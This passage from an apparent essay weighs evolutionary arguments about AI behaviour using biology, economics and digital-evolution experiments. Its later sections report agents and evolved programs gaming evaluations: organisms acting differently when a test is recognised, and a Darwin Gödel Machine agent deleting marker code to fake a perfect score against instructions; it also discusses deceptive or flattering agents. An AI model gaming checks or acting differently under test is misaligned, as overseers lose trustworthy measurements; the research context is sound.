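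Evolutionary reasoning is good for predicting which variants will spread if they exist, but poor for predicting when a missing variant will appear. Penicillin still kills the bacterium that causes strep throat after some 80 years of use, presumably because the mutations needed for resistance are very rare or too harmful to the bacterium.

Manufacturers need months to produce an influenza vaccine, so health officials have to choose its strains about a year before people are exposed to the virus. *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy* (Huddleston and Bedford, 2025) reports that genetic sequences become public about three months after doctors collect the samples, so forecasters are also unsure which strains are common today.

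To see why the forecast horizon matters so much, suppose a strain causes 20% of infections, and forecasters estimate that its odds grow by 4% a week but can't rule out 1% or 7%.

| Weekly growth in odds | Share after 4 weeks | Share after 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 30% |
| 4% | 23% | 66% |
| 7% | 25% | 89% |

The uncertainty hardly matters after a month, but after a year the same strain could be a minor one or nearly the only one. The forecast also assumes that no new mutation changes the ranking. *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees* explains that this is reasonable when success depends on many mutations with small effects, because the population then already contains fitter and less fit lineages, and forecasters can look for the fittest. It is less reasonable when success depends on rare mutations with large effects, because the strain that will dominate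 may not exist yet.

In all these successes, researchers had a measured trait, known variants, a known environment and a short forecast period. Even the forecast of ten thousand generations covered only a fifth as many generations as the record behind Lenski's curve, and he kept the conditions in the flasks the same. Forecasts got worse when any of the four was missing. Nobody had a citrate-eating variant to measure, and wasps seldom encounter overcrowded figs. Forecasters of AI behavior rarely have all four, because developers change the models, tests and uses within months, and the next influential design may not have been built yet.

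### Restraint for the good of the group

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals hold back from breeding when their numbers threaten the food supply. He interpreted communal displays, such as the flights of starlings at dusk, as a way for animals to gauge the size of their population. He argued that groups that bred without restraint would exhaust their food and die out, and that restrained groups would replace them.

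The biologist George Williams replied in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that restraint would usually disappear within each group first. Suppose one animal in a hundred ignores the restraint, leaves 10% more offspring than the others, and passes the habit on. Its descendants would make up half the group after about 48 generations. Restraint would survive only if unrestrained groups died out faster than this and restrained groups kept out immigrants, since a single unrestrained immigrant could start the process again. Few animals live in groups that meet both conditions.

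Apparent restraint can also have a simpler explanation, as the ornithologist David Lack argued. If a bird can feed four chicks well but would lose half of a brood of seven, it raises more young by laying four eggs. Godfrey-Smith (2001) recalls in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism* that Williams considered adaptation a "special and onerous" concept that biologists should use only when they need it.

Selection can reduce the population it acts on. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) repeats Lewontin's example of a mutation that doubles the number of eggs an animal lays. The mutation spreads quickly, but if food is limited, no more offspring survive than before. If the extra young attract a predator, the population may shrink while selection continues to favor laying more eggs.

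Williams didn't show that selection between groups is powerless. He had treated a surplus of daughters as a sign of such selection, because groups with more daughters grow faster, and he saw no good evidence of a surplus. A year later, Hamilton described wasps that had one. In the earlier example, the first mother to lay only 25 sons reaches 117 females, which is fewer than her partner's 133 but more than the population average of 100, because her extra daughters give both mothers' sons more mates. Her disadvantage can't build up within a group, since the daughters scatter and form new groups every generation. Wynne-Edwards mistakenly assumed that a benefit to the group was enough for a trait to evolve, without checking whether animals lived in groups of this kind.

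In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade deliberately selected among many small populations of flour beetles. Every 37 days, he founded new populations from those with the most adults in one treatment and from those with the fewest in another. Both treatments responded within three or four generations. In a comparison treatment, every population founded one successor, and selection among individuals cut the average population size from more than 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds.

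Wade selected beetle populations for small size, and any heritable trait that kept a population small counted. Follow-up tests found changes in egg-laying, development time and body weight, but also in cannibalism, which keeps a population small because the beetles eat eggs and young. Someone who agreed with Wynne-Edwards might have expected the beetles to breed with restraint. Muir's selection of whole cages of hens had a better result because a cage couldn't score well if its hens killed each other.

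### Why parasites do not always grow milder

For much of the 20th century, many doctors and biologists believed that parasites grow milder with time, because a parasite that kills its host loses its home. This reasoning resembles Wynne-Edwards's. Mildness may be good for the parasite species, but a harsher strain can displace a milder one if it infects more new hosts before its own host dies.

The trade-off theory, which replaced the old rule around 1980, compares strains by that number:

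new infections per host = infections per day × days before the host dies or recovers

Suppose a mild strain infects 0.1 new hosts a day for 40 days, a moderate one 0.3 a day for 20 days, and a deadly one 0.4 a day for 10 days. The mild and deadly strains each infect 4 new hosts and the moderate one infects 6, so selection favors the moderate strain. With different numbers, selection could favor the mild or the deadly strain.

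The best-known test began in 1950, when Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits. The virus killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, the virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues found that most strains in the wild had become less deadly, but the most common ones still killed roughly 70% to 95% of laboratory rabbits. Mosquitoes spread the virus from sores on the skin. The deadliest strains killed rabbits before many mosquitoes had bitten them, and the mildest produced too little virus in the skin to spread well.

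The early decline fitted both theories, but it stopped while the virus was still very dangerous, which fitted only one of them. Wild rabbits meanwhile evolved resistance, and some virus strains from later decades were again extremely lethal to laboratory rabbits, which had no resistance. Boudry's point that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts holds even for a virus that kills 99% of them.

To be useful, the trade-off theory also needs measurements of how transmission changes with deadliness. Without them, its supporters can explain almost any level of harm after the fact.

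### Gould and Lewontin's critique

Adaptationism is the practice of explaining traits by default as products of selection for their present use. Richard Lewontin and the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould began their attack on it with the example of St. Mark's Cathedral in Venice. Its dome rests on rounded arches, which leave tapering triangular spaces, or spandrels, between them. Any dome built on rounded arches has these spaces, whether or not there is a use for them. Artists decorated the ones in St. Mark's with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for the pictures.

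Living things have similar by-products. *Tyrannosaurus* probably used its tiny front legs for something, but Gould and Lewontin point out that this use wouldn't explain why they were smaller than its ancestors' front legs. The reduction may have come with changes in growth that enlarged the head and hind legs. Selection for one trait can therefore change another trait that was not itself selected for.

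History and body plan also limit what selection can produce. Walking upright strains human backs because the body plan evolved for four legs. Where several solutions would work, selection may not determine which one appears. On windy Bahamian coasts, populations of the land snail *Cerion* usually evolve thick, white, squat shells, but through 12 different combinations of growth patterns. A biologist who knows what the coast favors can therefore predict the usual shell, but not which combination a given population will use to build it.

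Chance, or drift, removes many useful variants before they can spread. A new mutation with an advantage of s has a probability of about 2s of becoming established, so one with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance. If 50 such mutations arise one after another, there is still about a 36% chance that all of them disappear.

Gould and Lewontin objected most to biologists who replaced a refuted story with another of the same kind. David Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterward. The returning males attacked the dummy and their own mates the first time, but did so less on later visits. Barash concluded that a male guards against infidelity while another male could still father the young. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had learned that the dummy was harmless. Barash could have tested this by showing males the dummy for the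 first time after egg-laying, but he didn't.

Other researchers repeated the experiment with a related species, and the males never attacked their mates after inspecting the dummy. The researchers kept the adaptive explanation, suggesting that females might be scarcer in their species, so a male that drove his mate away might not find another. If both aggression and its absence count as confirming the theory, then neither observation has a likelihood ratio far from 1, and the experiment gives no additional reason to believe the theory.

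Revising a theory after a failed prediction is sometimes legitimate. *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition* (Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues, 2023) deals with wasps that share a host in groups but produce far fewer sons than Hamilton's theory predicts. It proposes that some mothers suppress the sons of others, based on the separate observation that certain females seem to dominate the production of males. The bluebird researchers had no separate evidence that females were scarce.

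### Replies to the critique

Gould later said in *The Pattern of Life's History* that the paper disputed the idea that selection explains everything about the form of organisms, but did not reject natural selection itself, which obviously happens. Defenders of adaptationism could therefore accept many of the paper's examples and still think biologists should look for adaptations first.

The biologist Ernst Mayr defended asking what a structure is for on practical grounds, arguing that the question had produced centuries of progress in physiology. John Maynard Smith defended optimality models, which calculate the trait that would give the highest fitness under stated conditions. He denied that using them requires believing that nature finds the optimum, though he accepted that they would be useless if organisms weren't well suited to survive and reproduce. Their wrong predictions can also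 be informative. When *Nasonia* females lay 25.6% sons instead of the predicted 14%, biologists have a difference of known size to explain, which the bluebird story did not give them.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober proposed testing adaptationism by checking, for each of many traits, whether a model that includes only selection predicts as well as one that also includes drift, constraint and other causes. Critics pointed out that a model without selection might do equally well. Godfrey-Smith therefore prefers to compare equally complex models, some describing selection in detail and others describing other causes. He also shows that the two sides were often arguing about different claims, because adaptationism covers three independent ones.

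| Kind of adaptationism | Claim | Bearing on a forecast about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Selection is so powerful that it usually predicts the outcome by itself | Would support the forecast if it held for AI populations |
| Explanatory | The apparent design of organisms is biology's central problem, and selection solves it | None, since it concerns which questions matter most |
| Methodological | Looking for adaptations is the best way to do research | A reason to investigate selection on AI, but no evidence about its results |

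A biologist can hold one of these views and reject the others. Godfrey-Smith reads Richard Dawkins, for most of *The Blind Watchmaker*, as an explanatory adaptationist who doesn't need the empirical claim. Even if selection accounted for only 1% of genetic change, Dawkins would still regard that 1% as the part worth explaining. Natural selection owes its prestige largely to explaining things like eyes, which took a very long time to evolve and which biologists could examine before explaining them. An argument that selection will give AI a particular trait needs the empirical claim to hold for engineered products over a few years.

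### Five questions for an evolutionary forecast

These failures suggest asking anyone who forecasts behavior from selection which trait will spread, which alternatives it competes against, how successors inherit it, what selects for it, and how many generations the spread will take.

The claim that "selection will make AI power-seeking" could refer to resisting shutdown, gathering money or asking for more permissions than a task requires, and the evidence for one may not apply to the others. To assess the claim about permissions, a forecaster should compare an agent that asks for too many with an equally capable agent that takes only the access it needs. If the first agent wins merely because it is better at its job, then selection favored ability, and the extra requests may be a spandrel, a by-product that developers could remove without losing anything. Whether the next model inherits the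 habit depends on whether the habit lies in weights, instructions or training data that the two models share. Customers could select for the habit if they like agents that never stop mid-task to ask for access, but security staff could select against it by banning those agents.

The number of generations matters too. At Lo and Zhao's pace of three months to a year per cycle, a decade contains 10 to 40 generations. If grasping agents start at 10% of the population and their ratio to other agents grows by 5% per generation, they reach 15% of the population after 10 generations and 44% after 40. A forecaster who expects them to dominate within a few years therefore has to argue for a much larger advantage or a cause other than selection.

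"Selection will make AI cooperative" is just as vague until someone specifies who receives the help. An agent might help its user, other agents or the public, and their interests can conflict. A helpful agent's most important rival may be one that appears equally helpful for less effort, rather than one that is openly hostile. If developers train helpfulness into each new model, it persists because they continue to want it, so its persistence would be weak evidence that helpful systems outcompete others. A claim that people and AI will prosper together repeats Wynne-Edwards's mistake unless the systems that contribute most to that prosperity also leave more copies. Partnerships in nature are also a poor guide to timing, since they formed over far more generations than AI will have in the next decade.

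Once their missing details are specified, the two forecasts may not conflict. If customers keep the agents that serve them best and nobody checks how those agents get results, selection could favor agents that are devoted to their users and also take every permission they can get.

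## Evolutionary arguments in politics, economics and early forecasts about machines

Biologists counted eggs and dead rabbits, and eventually corrected their mistaken ideas that birds restrain their breeding and that parasites evolve to be mild. People who applied natural selection to society, business and machines had much less data to test their claims. For more than a century they drew opposite conclusions from the same theory, as people now do about AI.

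### Competition, cooperation and eugenics

The British philosopher Herbert Spencer, who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864, used evolution to argue for a very small state. He and the Yale sociologist William Graham Sumner wanted governments to leave economic competition largely alone. The Russian geographer and anarchist Peter Kropotkin used evolution to argue for having no state at all. In Siberia he had seen animals struggle mainly against cold and hunger, not against each other, and he concluded in *Mutual Aid* (1902) that the species whose members help one another do best.

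Neither side stated clearly when its argument would hold. Kropotkin showed that cooperation is common and useful, but he didn't explain what stops an individual from taking help and giving none. Williams later found the same gap in Wynne-Edwards's theory. Admirers of competition often treated the rich as the fittest, but fitness means leaving more descendants, and by the late 19th century poor families in Britain had more children than rich ones.

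In an 1893 lecture, Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, objected to treating evolution as a moral guide. He accepted that the struggle for existence had produced human beings but held that moral progress depends on resisting that struggle rather than imitating it.

Eugenics, which Darwin's cousin Francis Galton named in 1883, was a grave misuse of evolutionary ideas. Eugenicists noticed the difference in family size and wanted the state to intervene in human reproduction, as breeders do with domestic animals. In the 20th century, American states sterilized more than 60,000 people whom officials considered unfit, many of them without consent. Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000 people and went on to murder large numbers of disabled patients.

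Forced sterilization would have been a terrible wrong even if the genetics behind it had been sound, which it wasn't. Officials blamed heredity for poverty and crime without good evidence. Even when a condition is inherited, sterilization can be almost useless for reducing it. If a condition requires two copies of a rare gene variant and affects one person in 10,000, about 99% of the copies are in healthy carriers. Sterilizing every affected person would take about 41 generations, or roughly 1,000 years, to halve the number of cases.

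Writers often group Spencer, Sumner and the eugenicists together as "social Darwinists", but historians dispute the label. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, traces its popularity to a 1944 book by the historian Richard Hofstadter. A search of English-language academic journals found only nine uses before 1914. Progressive reformers also appealed to evolution, and racist and eugenic ideas were widespread among them. Spencer and Sumner didn't hold all the views later writers attributed to them. Sumner, for example, opposed the American annexation of the Philippines. Levallois reports wide agreement that the label misleads more than it helps, though he thinks calling social Darwinism a myth goes too far.

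In a much-quoted remark included in Hofstadter's book, John D. Rockefeller Jr. compared the growth of a large business to an American Beauty rose, which reaches its full splendor only if the early buds around it are sacrificed. Rockefeller called this a law of nature and of God, but his example depends on a gardener choosing to remove the buds.

### Selection among firms

Economics has the closest parallel to the AI debate, because Hendrycks also relies on market selection. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, asked how economists can predict what firms will do when managers can't foresee the results of their decisions. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. If only one road has gas stations, an observer who knows which one can predict where the traffic will soon be, even though none of the travelers planned well. If someone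 moves the gasoline to another road, the traffic will shift without any traveler changing course. In a market, profit takes the place of gasoline. Firms imitate successful competitors, which provides heredity, and their innovations and copying errors provide variation.

Managers' stated intentions can therefore be a poor guide to what an industry will do. Suppose wages rise and every manager says that the firm won't change its workforce. Firms that already use less labor will still have lower costs, and a larger share of them will survive. The average firm will then use less labor, even if no firm has changed its workforce.

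The same could happen with AI. Suppose half of all sales go to developers whose models flatter users and half to developers whose models don't. No developer changes its policy, but sales grow by 20% a year in the first group and 10% in the second. After ten years, the flattering models have about 70% of sales. Boudry and Friederich are right that developers choose what to build, but customers can still change the mix of models sold without any developer deciding to change it.

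Alchian claimed less for this process than people often remember. He argued that a firm needs some profit to survive, not the most possible, so it only has to do better than its actual competitors. In a race, he wrote, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." A firm can also last a long time through luck, so its survival does not prove good management. For example, if two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins once a second for eight hours a day, each pair stopping when its score was level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

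In 1953, Milton Friedman argued that firms behave as if they were maximizing their expected returns with full knowledge of costs and demand, because a business that behaves otherwise tends to lose resources. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, a 2017 review, describes Alchian's version of the argument as much milder. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists see Alchian's paper as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists see it as a defense of the assumption that firms maximize profit.

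### Objections from Penrose and Winter

The economist Edith Penrose argued in reply to Alchian in 1952 that an analogy explains something only if the two processes have enough in common, and that firms differ from organisms because people run them deliberately. Alchian answered that he had used biology only to make his ideas clearer. Penrose then quoted his own statement that his approach embodied the principles of evolution and natural selection. She also worried that biological language made the growth of large firms seem natural, even inevitable, and drew attention away from ethics and public policy.

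Her point about purpose limits the analogy, because a firm can abandon a failing strategy before it goes bankrupt, and an AI developer can withdraw a harmful model before customers stop using it. But her point doesn't refute Alchian, who allowed for deliberate behavior and argued that selection works with or without it.

Penrose also had political reasons to distrust such analogies. She had worked for a prominent New Deal official, and in 1953 she became secretary of a fund to defend Owen Lattimore, a Johns Hopkins professor whom Senator Joseph McCarthy had accused of spying for the Soviet Union. Levallois finds that her criticism of biological analogies was consistent with her opposition to conservatism, but doesn't claim that one caused the other. Politics can influence people to reject evolutionary arguments as well as to use them.

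Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in his Yale dissertation, *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). His models of an evolving industry showed that the claim depended on several assumptions Friedman hadn't mentioned, as Winter (2016) recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*.

The assumption of heredity, which for firms means that behavior persists from year to year, can matter a lot. Friedman allowed a firm's behavior to come from habit or from chance, but selection affects the two very differently. Suppose half of an industry's capital belongs to firms that set good prices this year, and that each year the firms that price well grow by 10% while the others don't grow. If good pricing is a lasting habit, the firms with that habit own 72% of the capital after ten years. If a coin toss decides each firm's pricing every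 year, firms that price well still own only about half on average, because those that priced well one year are no more likely than the others to do so the next.

Even with perfect heredity, more than a quarter of the capital in this example is still in badly run firms after a decade. If costs or tastes change before then, a different habit may become the profitable one, and selection has to start again.

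### What later theory and data found

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews later attempts to work out when Friedman's claim holds. If prices are fixed and all firms have the same technology, firms that maximize profit and reinvest their earnings come to dominate. But in a real market, prices change as some firms grow and others shrink. The most profitable way to run a firm can then depend on how much capital each kind of firm already has, and in Blume and Easley's own model, inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

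AI markets could work in a similar way. A deceptive sales agent may earn the most while nearly all other agents are honest and customers trust them, but it may lose that advantage once deception is common and customers start to check what agents tell them.

Maximizing expected profit can also make a firm less likely to survive. Owners who want the highest expected payout withdraw money once the firm's reserves reach a certain level, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Gamblers face the same conflict between expected gain and survival. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a winning bet doubles the stake. Betting everything on heads each time gives a gambler the highest expected wealth, but only about a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten tosses. A gambler who follows the Kelly rule, which maximizes long-run growth, bets a fifth of their money each time, and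 their wealth grows by about 2% per toss in the long run. Lo and Zhao's argument that helping people can insure an AI lineage against failures relies on the same principle.

Selection among investors also depends on the market. If people can trade claims on every possible future event and are equally patient, investors with accurate beliefs end up with all the wealth. Without such a complete market, overoptimistic investors can push asset prices so high that better-informed investors choose to spend more now and save less. The better-informed investors then lose their share of wealth, even though their choices are rational.

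Data on organizations only partly support the idea that markets weed out weaker competitors. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes evidence that exposure to competition improves performance, but also that what an organization has learned can become a handicap when conditions change. Models calibrated to extensive data took a very long time to approach a stable state, and weaker strategies often survived if they had become established early. Another study predicted that size would protect large organizations from failure even when they were weak competitors, and found that large survivors did put less competitive pressure on others.

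These results weaken any argument that goes directly from "AI companies compete" to a particular kind of AI. Economists have studied markets with many firms for decades and still can't assume that competition selects for efficiency, even though efficiency is much closer than selfishness to what customers pay for. A few large AI developers with famous brands and plenty of money may keep a weak product on the market for years. Customers can also choose only among the products on offer, so they can't reward a model that admits its mistakes if every leading model hides them.

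### Forecasts about evolving machines

Between 1863 and 1872, Butler drew several different forecasts about machines from Darwin's theory, which Taylor and Dorin (2018) trace in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*. In his 1863 letter, he tied the machines' kindness to their dependence on people, but he also imagined that they might one day develop reproductive organs of their own. In 1865 he described machines as extensions of the human body that would improve people's physical and mental abilities. By 1872, in his novel *Erewhon*, they had become something like parasites, which exploited people's preference for material over spiritual interests and got them to spend enormous effort on breeding better machines.

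Many forecasts also assumed that evolution progresses toward intelligence. Boudry and Friederich attribute this to an outdated view of natural selection as a force that drives life toward perfection. On that view, machines were the obvious next stage. S. Fowler Wright's story *Automata* (1929) presents a machine takeover as that stage, and in John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) the last people console themselves that evolution will continue through their machines.

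Natural selection has no general direction. Cave fish have lost their sight and tapeworms their guts because these no longer contributed enough to fitness. Machines have become far more capable since Butler's time, but engineers and companies were trying to make them so. The forecasters were right about the trend, but that is little evidence for their belief that evolution always leads to greater intelligence.

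Other parts of the old forecasts named checkable conditions. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, who later helped found modern economics, described a learning machine with a brain of wheels and connecting bands. He speculated that it might make others like itself, with slight accidental differences, and that those best at getting fuel would stay active longest. His account contains all three of Lewontin's conditions, a century before Lewontin stated them, and doesn't rely on a general tendency toward progress.

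Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is about control over reproduction. Robots do most of the work in the factory that makes them, but they can't make more robots without a secret formula that the human managers keep in a safe. When the robots rebel, the managers have only the formula left to bargain with.

In 1991 J. Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin argued that self-reproducing artificial life could evolve beyond human control. As Lo and Zhao summarize the essay, early artificial life-forms would depend on people to reproduce and evolve, but autonomous systems that modify themselves could follow. Farmer and Belin therefore wanted people to start shaping that evolution early.

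| Forecast | Condition to check |
|---|---|
| Machines will treat people kindly (Butler, 1863) | They need people for fuel, repair and reproduction |
| Machines will inherit useful instincts (Marshall, about 1867) | They make slightly different copies of themselves, and some copies get more fuel |
| Machines will live off people like parasites (Butler, 1872) | People keep paying to improve machines that harm them |
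| Rebellious robots will die out (the managers' hope in Čapek, 1920) | People alone hold something that the robots need to reproduce |
| Partnership will give way to independence (Farmer and Belin, 1991) | Artificial life can modify and reproduce itself without people |

The conditions deserve more attention than the forecasts attached to them. Lo and Zhao's model showed that Butler's condition was incomplete, but unlike a belief in evolutionary progress, it gave later researchers something to model and measure.

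The early writers paid little attention to human control. Taylor and Dorin think that, of the works they reviewed, only Čapek's seriously considers whether people could control the robots' reproduction. The physicist J. D. Bernal assumed in 1929 that people would keep artificial life subordinate and let it evolve freely only in experiments, but he didn't develop the point. The difference between breeding and blind selection, which dominates the 2026 exchange between Boudry and his critics, therefore had little influence on the older forecasts. Many of these forecasts were fiction, and a machine that stays useful and obedient makes a dull story. The large number of imagined takeovers is therefore not evidence that takeovers are likely.

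### How much the record should count

Misusing a theory doesn't make it false. Sterilization laws have no bearing on whether Hamilton's formula predicts the share of sons in a wasp's brood. But the record is evidence about a form of argument, in which someone observes that a thing competes or cooperates and then declares what evolution will do with it. If nine in ten supporters of free markets conclude that evolution favors free markets, and the same share of welfare state supporters conclude that it favors the welfare state, then we learn a lot about a speaker's politics from either conclusion and very little about evolution.

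Participants in the AI debate have commitments too. Yann LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist when he and Zador argued that AI would have no drive to survive, and Hendrycks directs a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of AI. Their jobs don't show that either man is wrong. But each already had reason to hold his view, so learning only that he found evolutionary support for it should barely change a reader's estimate of how AI will behave.

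The comparison with politics has limits. Spencer and Kropotkin were recommending ways to organize society, so Huxley could object that nature is no guide to morals. That objection doesn't apply to Hendrycks, who predicts selfish AI because he wants to prevent it. Forecasts about AI are also easier to test than claims about the future of nations, because researchers can compare the AI systems that spread with those that don't.

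An investigator could test the prediction that markets will favor deceptive AI agents by checking whether deceptive agents keep more customers than equally capable honest ones, and whether the deceptive agents' successors are deceptive too. The results would count as evidence regardless of the politics of the person who made the prediction.

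## Experiments with evolving programs and language-model agents

Researchers can let programs multiply in a simulated environment and record which ones spread, rather than wait to see which AI agents survive in a market. They know what each program inherits and can repeat a run with one condition changed, which is impossible with an industry or with human evolution. Early experiments used programs a few dozen instructions long, and many recent ones use language models.

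### Programs that live off other programs

In 1990 the biologist Tom Ray started Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory held programs that did nothing but copy themselves. According to *The artificial life lesson*, an essay on a software company's blog, the first program was 80 instructions long. Copying errors produced variants, and nobody picked which variants survived. When memory filled up, the system deleted the oldest programs and those that made the most errors, so programs that copied themselves quickly tended to take over.

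Shorter programs took less time to copy, and within hours some had only 45 instructions. Parasites appeared that had no copying routine and ran a neighbor's instead. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) also lists hosts immune to parasites, parasites that got around the immunity, and hyper-parasites that took processor time from parasites. It also describes programs that cooperated with identical neighbors, and cheaters that exploited the cooperators.

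People who expect AI agents to exploit each other could cite Tierra, and so could people who expect them to cooperate, since both behaviors evolved from a single ancestor program. Ray planned neither, but his rules made both possible by letting a program run its neighbor's code. Whether AI agents exploit each other may likewise depend on details such as whether one agent can use up another's computing budget.

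Avida, a later platform of the same kind, lets programs earn extra processor time by performing logical operations. In 2014 Luis Zaman and colleagues used it to compare host programs that evolved alongside parasites with hosts that evolved alone. A parasite could infect a host only if the two performed some of the same operations, so hosts could escape by taking up operations the parasites lacked. Hosts with parasites evolved much more complex operations than hosts that evolved alone, which is good evidence that the arms race itself produced the complexity.

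Selection can also fail to produce a complex trait that it would favor. In 2003 Richard Lenski and three collaborators rewarded Avida programs for performing an operation called EQU. *The artificial life lesson* recounts that EQU often evolved when the simpler operations it builds on were also rewarded, but never when only EQU was. Anyone who predicts that selection will give AI an elaborate trait, such as years of concealed disloyalty, should therefore explain why selection would also favor the partial versions.

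People wrote the first replicators for Tierra and Avida. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas's team instead started with random programs, which interacted until a self-replicator arose and took over. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added arithmetic to this setup in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They filled 32 grids with a total of 524,288 random 32-byte programs. Mutations occasionally changed a byte, and each program took an arithmetic test. Pairs of programs then ran as a single program, which could overwrite one with a copy of the other. Passing the test raised a program's chance of starting such an encounter from 30% to as much as 100%, but the program still had to copy itself.

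The first replicators to spread used nearly all their 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, they overwrote programs that could do arithmetic, so the number of solved problems fell. A more compact replicator later displaced them, and the number of solved problems rose because it left room for arithmetic. In a control without the arithmetic test, the compact replicator still took over, but more slowly. Mutations were also less likely to break it. The reward for arithmetic therefore sped up the takeover but wasn't its only cause.

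For a while, the best replicators crowded out useful programs even though the experimenters were rewarding usefulness. When Cicala and colleagues had the system do the copying instead, populations solved more of the harder problems. Replicators could also crowd out useful systems among feral AI, which would copy itself. This is less likely with a company's models, because the company copies them.

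### Meeting the measure and missing the intention

In many experiments, people select programs by writing a formula that scores each one. Lehman and colleagues collected cases in which programs scored well without doing what the researchers wanted. In 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for average speed over ten seconds. He hoped for limbs or snakelike movement but got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. In one task, GenProg, a system that repairs software by mutating it and favoring versions that pass more tests, had to fix a faulty sorting program. The winning version always returned an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another task, the tests compared each program's output with a file of correct answers. One version deleted the file, after which even broken programs got perfect scores.

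The collection can't show how often this happens, because its editors chose 32 stories from 90 submissions and were looking for surprises. In the GenProg cases, researchers eventually solved the problem by changing the measure or forbidding certain behavior.

One case is directly relevant to testing AI. Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms whose copying speed couldn't improve. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and organisms had evolved that stopped copying when they received them. Ofria then varied the inputs at random, but organisms evolved that performed the speed-increasing operations only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.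 He solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

Ofria's test removed fast mutants, so any mutation that made an organism fast everywhere except in the test could spread. Selection alone can therefore produce behavior that depends on whether a test is under way, at least when the test is recognizable and the trait it selects against is an advantage elsewhere. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI system would already have to be selfish to have a motive for hiding its selfishness, but Ofria's organisms evolved this behavior without having motives.

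In the digital soup, Cicala and colleagues gave programs that passed the arithmetic test a smaller advantage the more steps they took. With their usual penalty, a program that passed had a 70% chance of starting an encounter if it ran for all 512 permitted steps and a 97% chance if it stopped after 50. In a minority of runs, programs similarly evolved to stop early during the test but not during encounters. They could do so because one memory register always held zero in an encounter and usually held another number in the test.

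Language models now supply the variation in some experiments of this kind. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only the software around the model evolved. In each step, an agent read the logs of its test results, proposed an improvement and edited a copy of its code. Agents with higher benchmark scores and fewer offspring were more likely to become parents. After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20%. On a second benchmark, scores rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

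Zhang and colleagues also tested two variants of their system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and in the other, each change built on the latest working version instead of an archive of earlier agents. Both did worse than the full system, which is evidence that inherited improvements and the archive matter.

A separate run was supposed to stop agents from reporting tool use that never happened. The scoring program detected false reports by looking for special markers. One lineage got a perfect score after two changes because an agent had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Another lineage scored 1.67 out of 2 by actually reducing false reports. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they found that this kind of gaming was more common when the code was visible.

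In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can't edit the rule that chooses parents. The later Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent partly by its descendants, much as Harris's lineage exponent does. Hyperagents, another later system, mentioned in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. As agents gain control of more of the process, it becomes less safe to assume that people still control selection the way breeders do.

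### Language-model agents in games

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a donor game to study selection among agents. Twelve agents running on the same model start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds they pair up, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives double. No two agents meet twice, but donors see how much the recipient last gave and a little of what earlier partners gave. After the last round, the six richest agents survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own. The new agents thus inherit strategies, and the model introduces variation when it rewrites them.

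Vallinder and Hughes ran the game for ten generations, five times with each of three models. Cooperation grew in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five with GPT-4o. In several runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash, it grew at first and then collapsed. The three Claude runs in which cooperation grew began with average donations of 50% to 54%, and the other two began with 44% and 47%. This fits the idea that cooperation has to start above some threshold, but even if starting donations made no difference, those three runs would have the highest starting averages one time in ten by chance.

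In a second version, agents could also punish a partner by spending some of their own wealth to destroy twice as much of the partner's. Gemini agents did so in 14.29% of encounters and became much poorer. Claude agents did so in only 0.06% and became somewhat richer than in the original game.

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a simulated world where they could gather food, trade and attack. An agent that ran out of food died. The main experiment varied how much food agents used per turn.

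| Food used per turn | Trades | Attacks | Turns played | Trades per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 11 and 12 | 76 and 85 | 60 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 60 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 58 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 20 | 0.40 |

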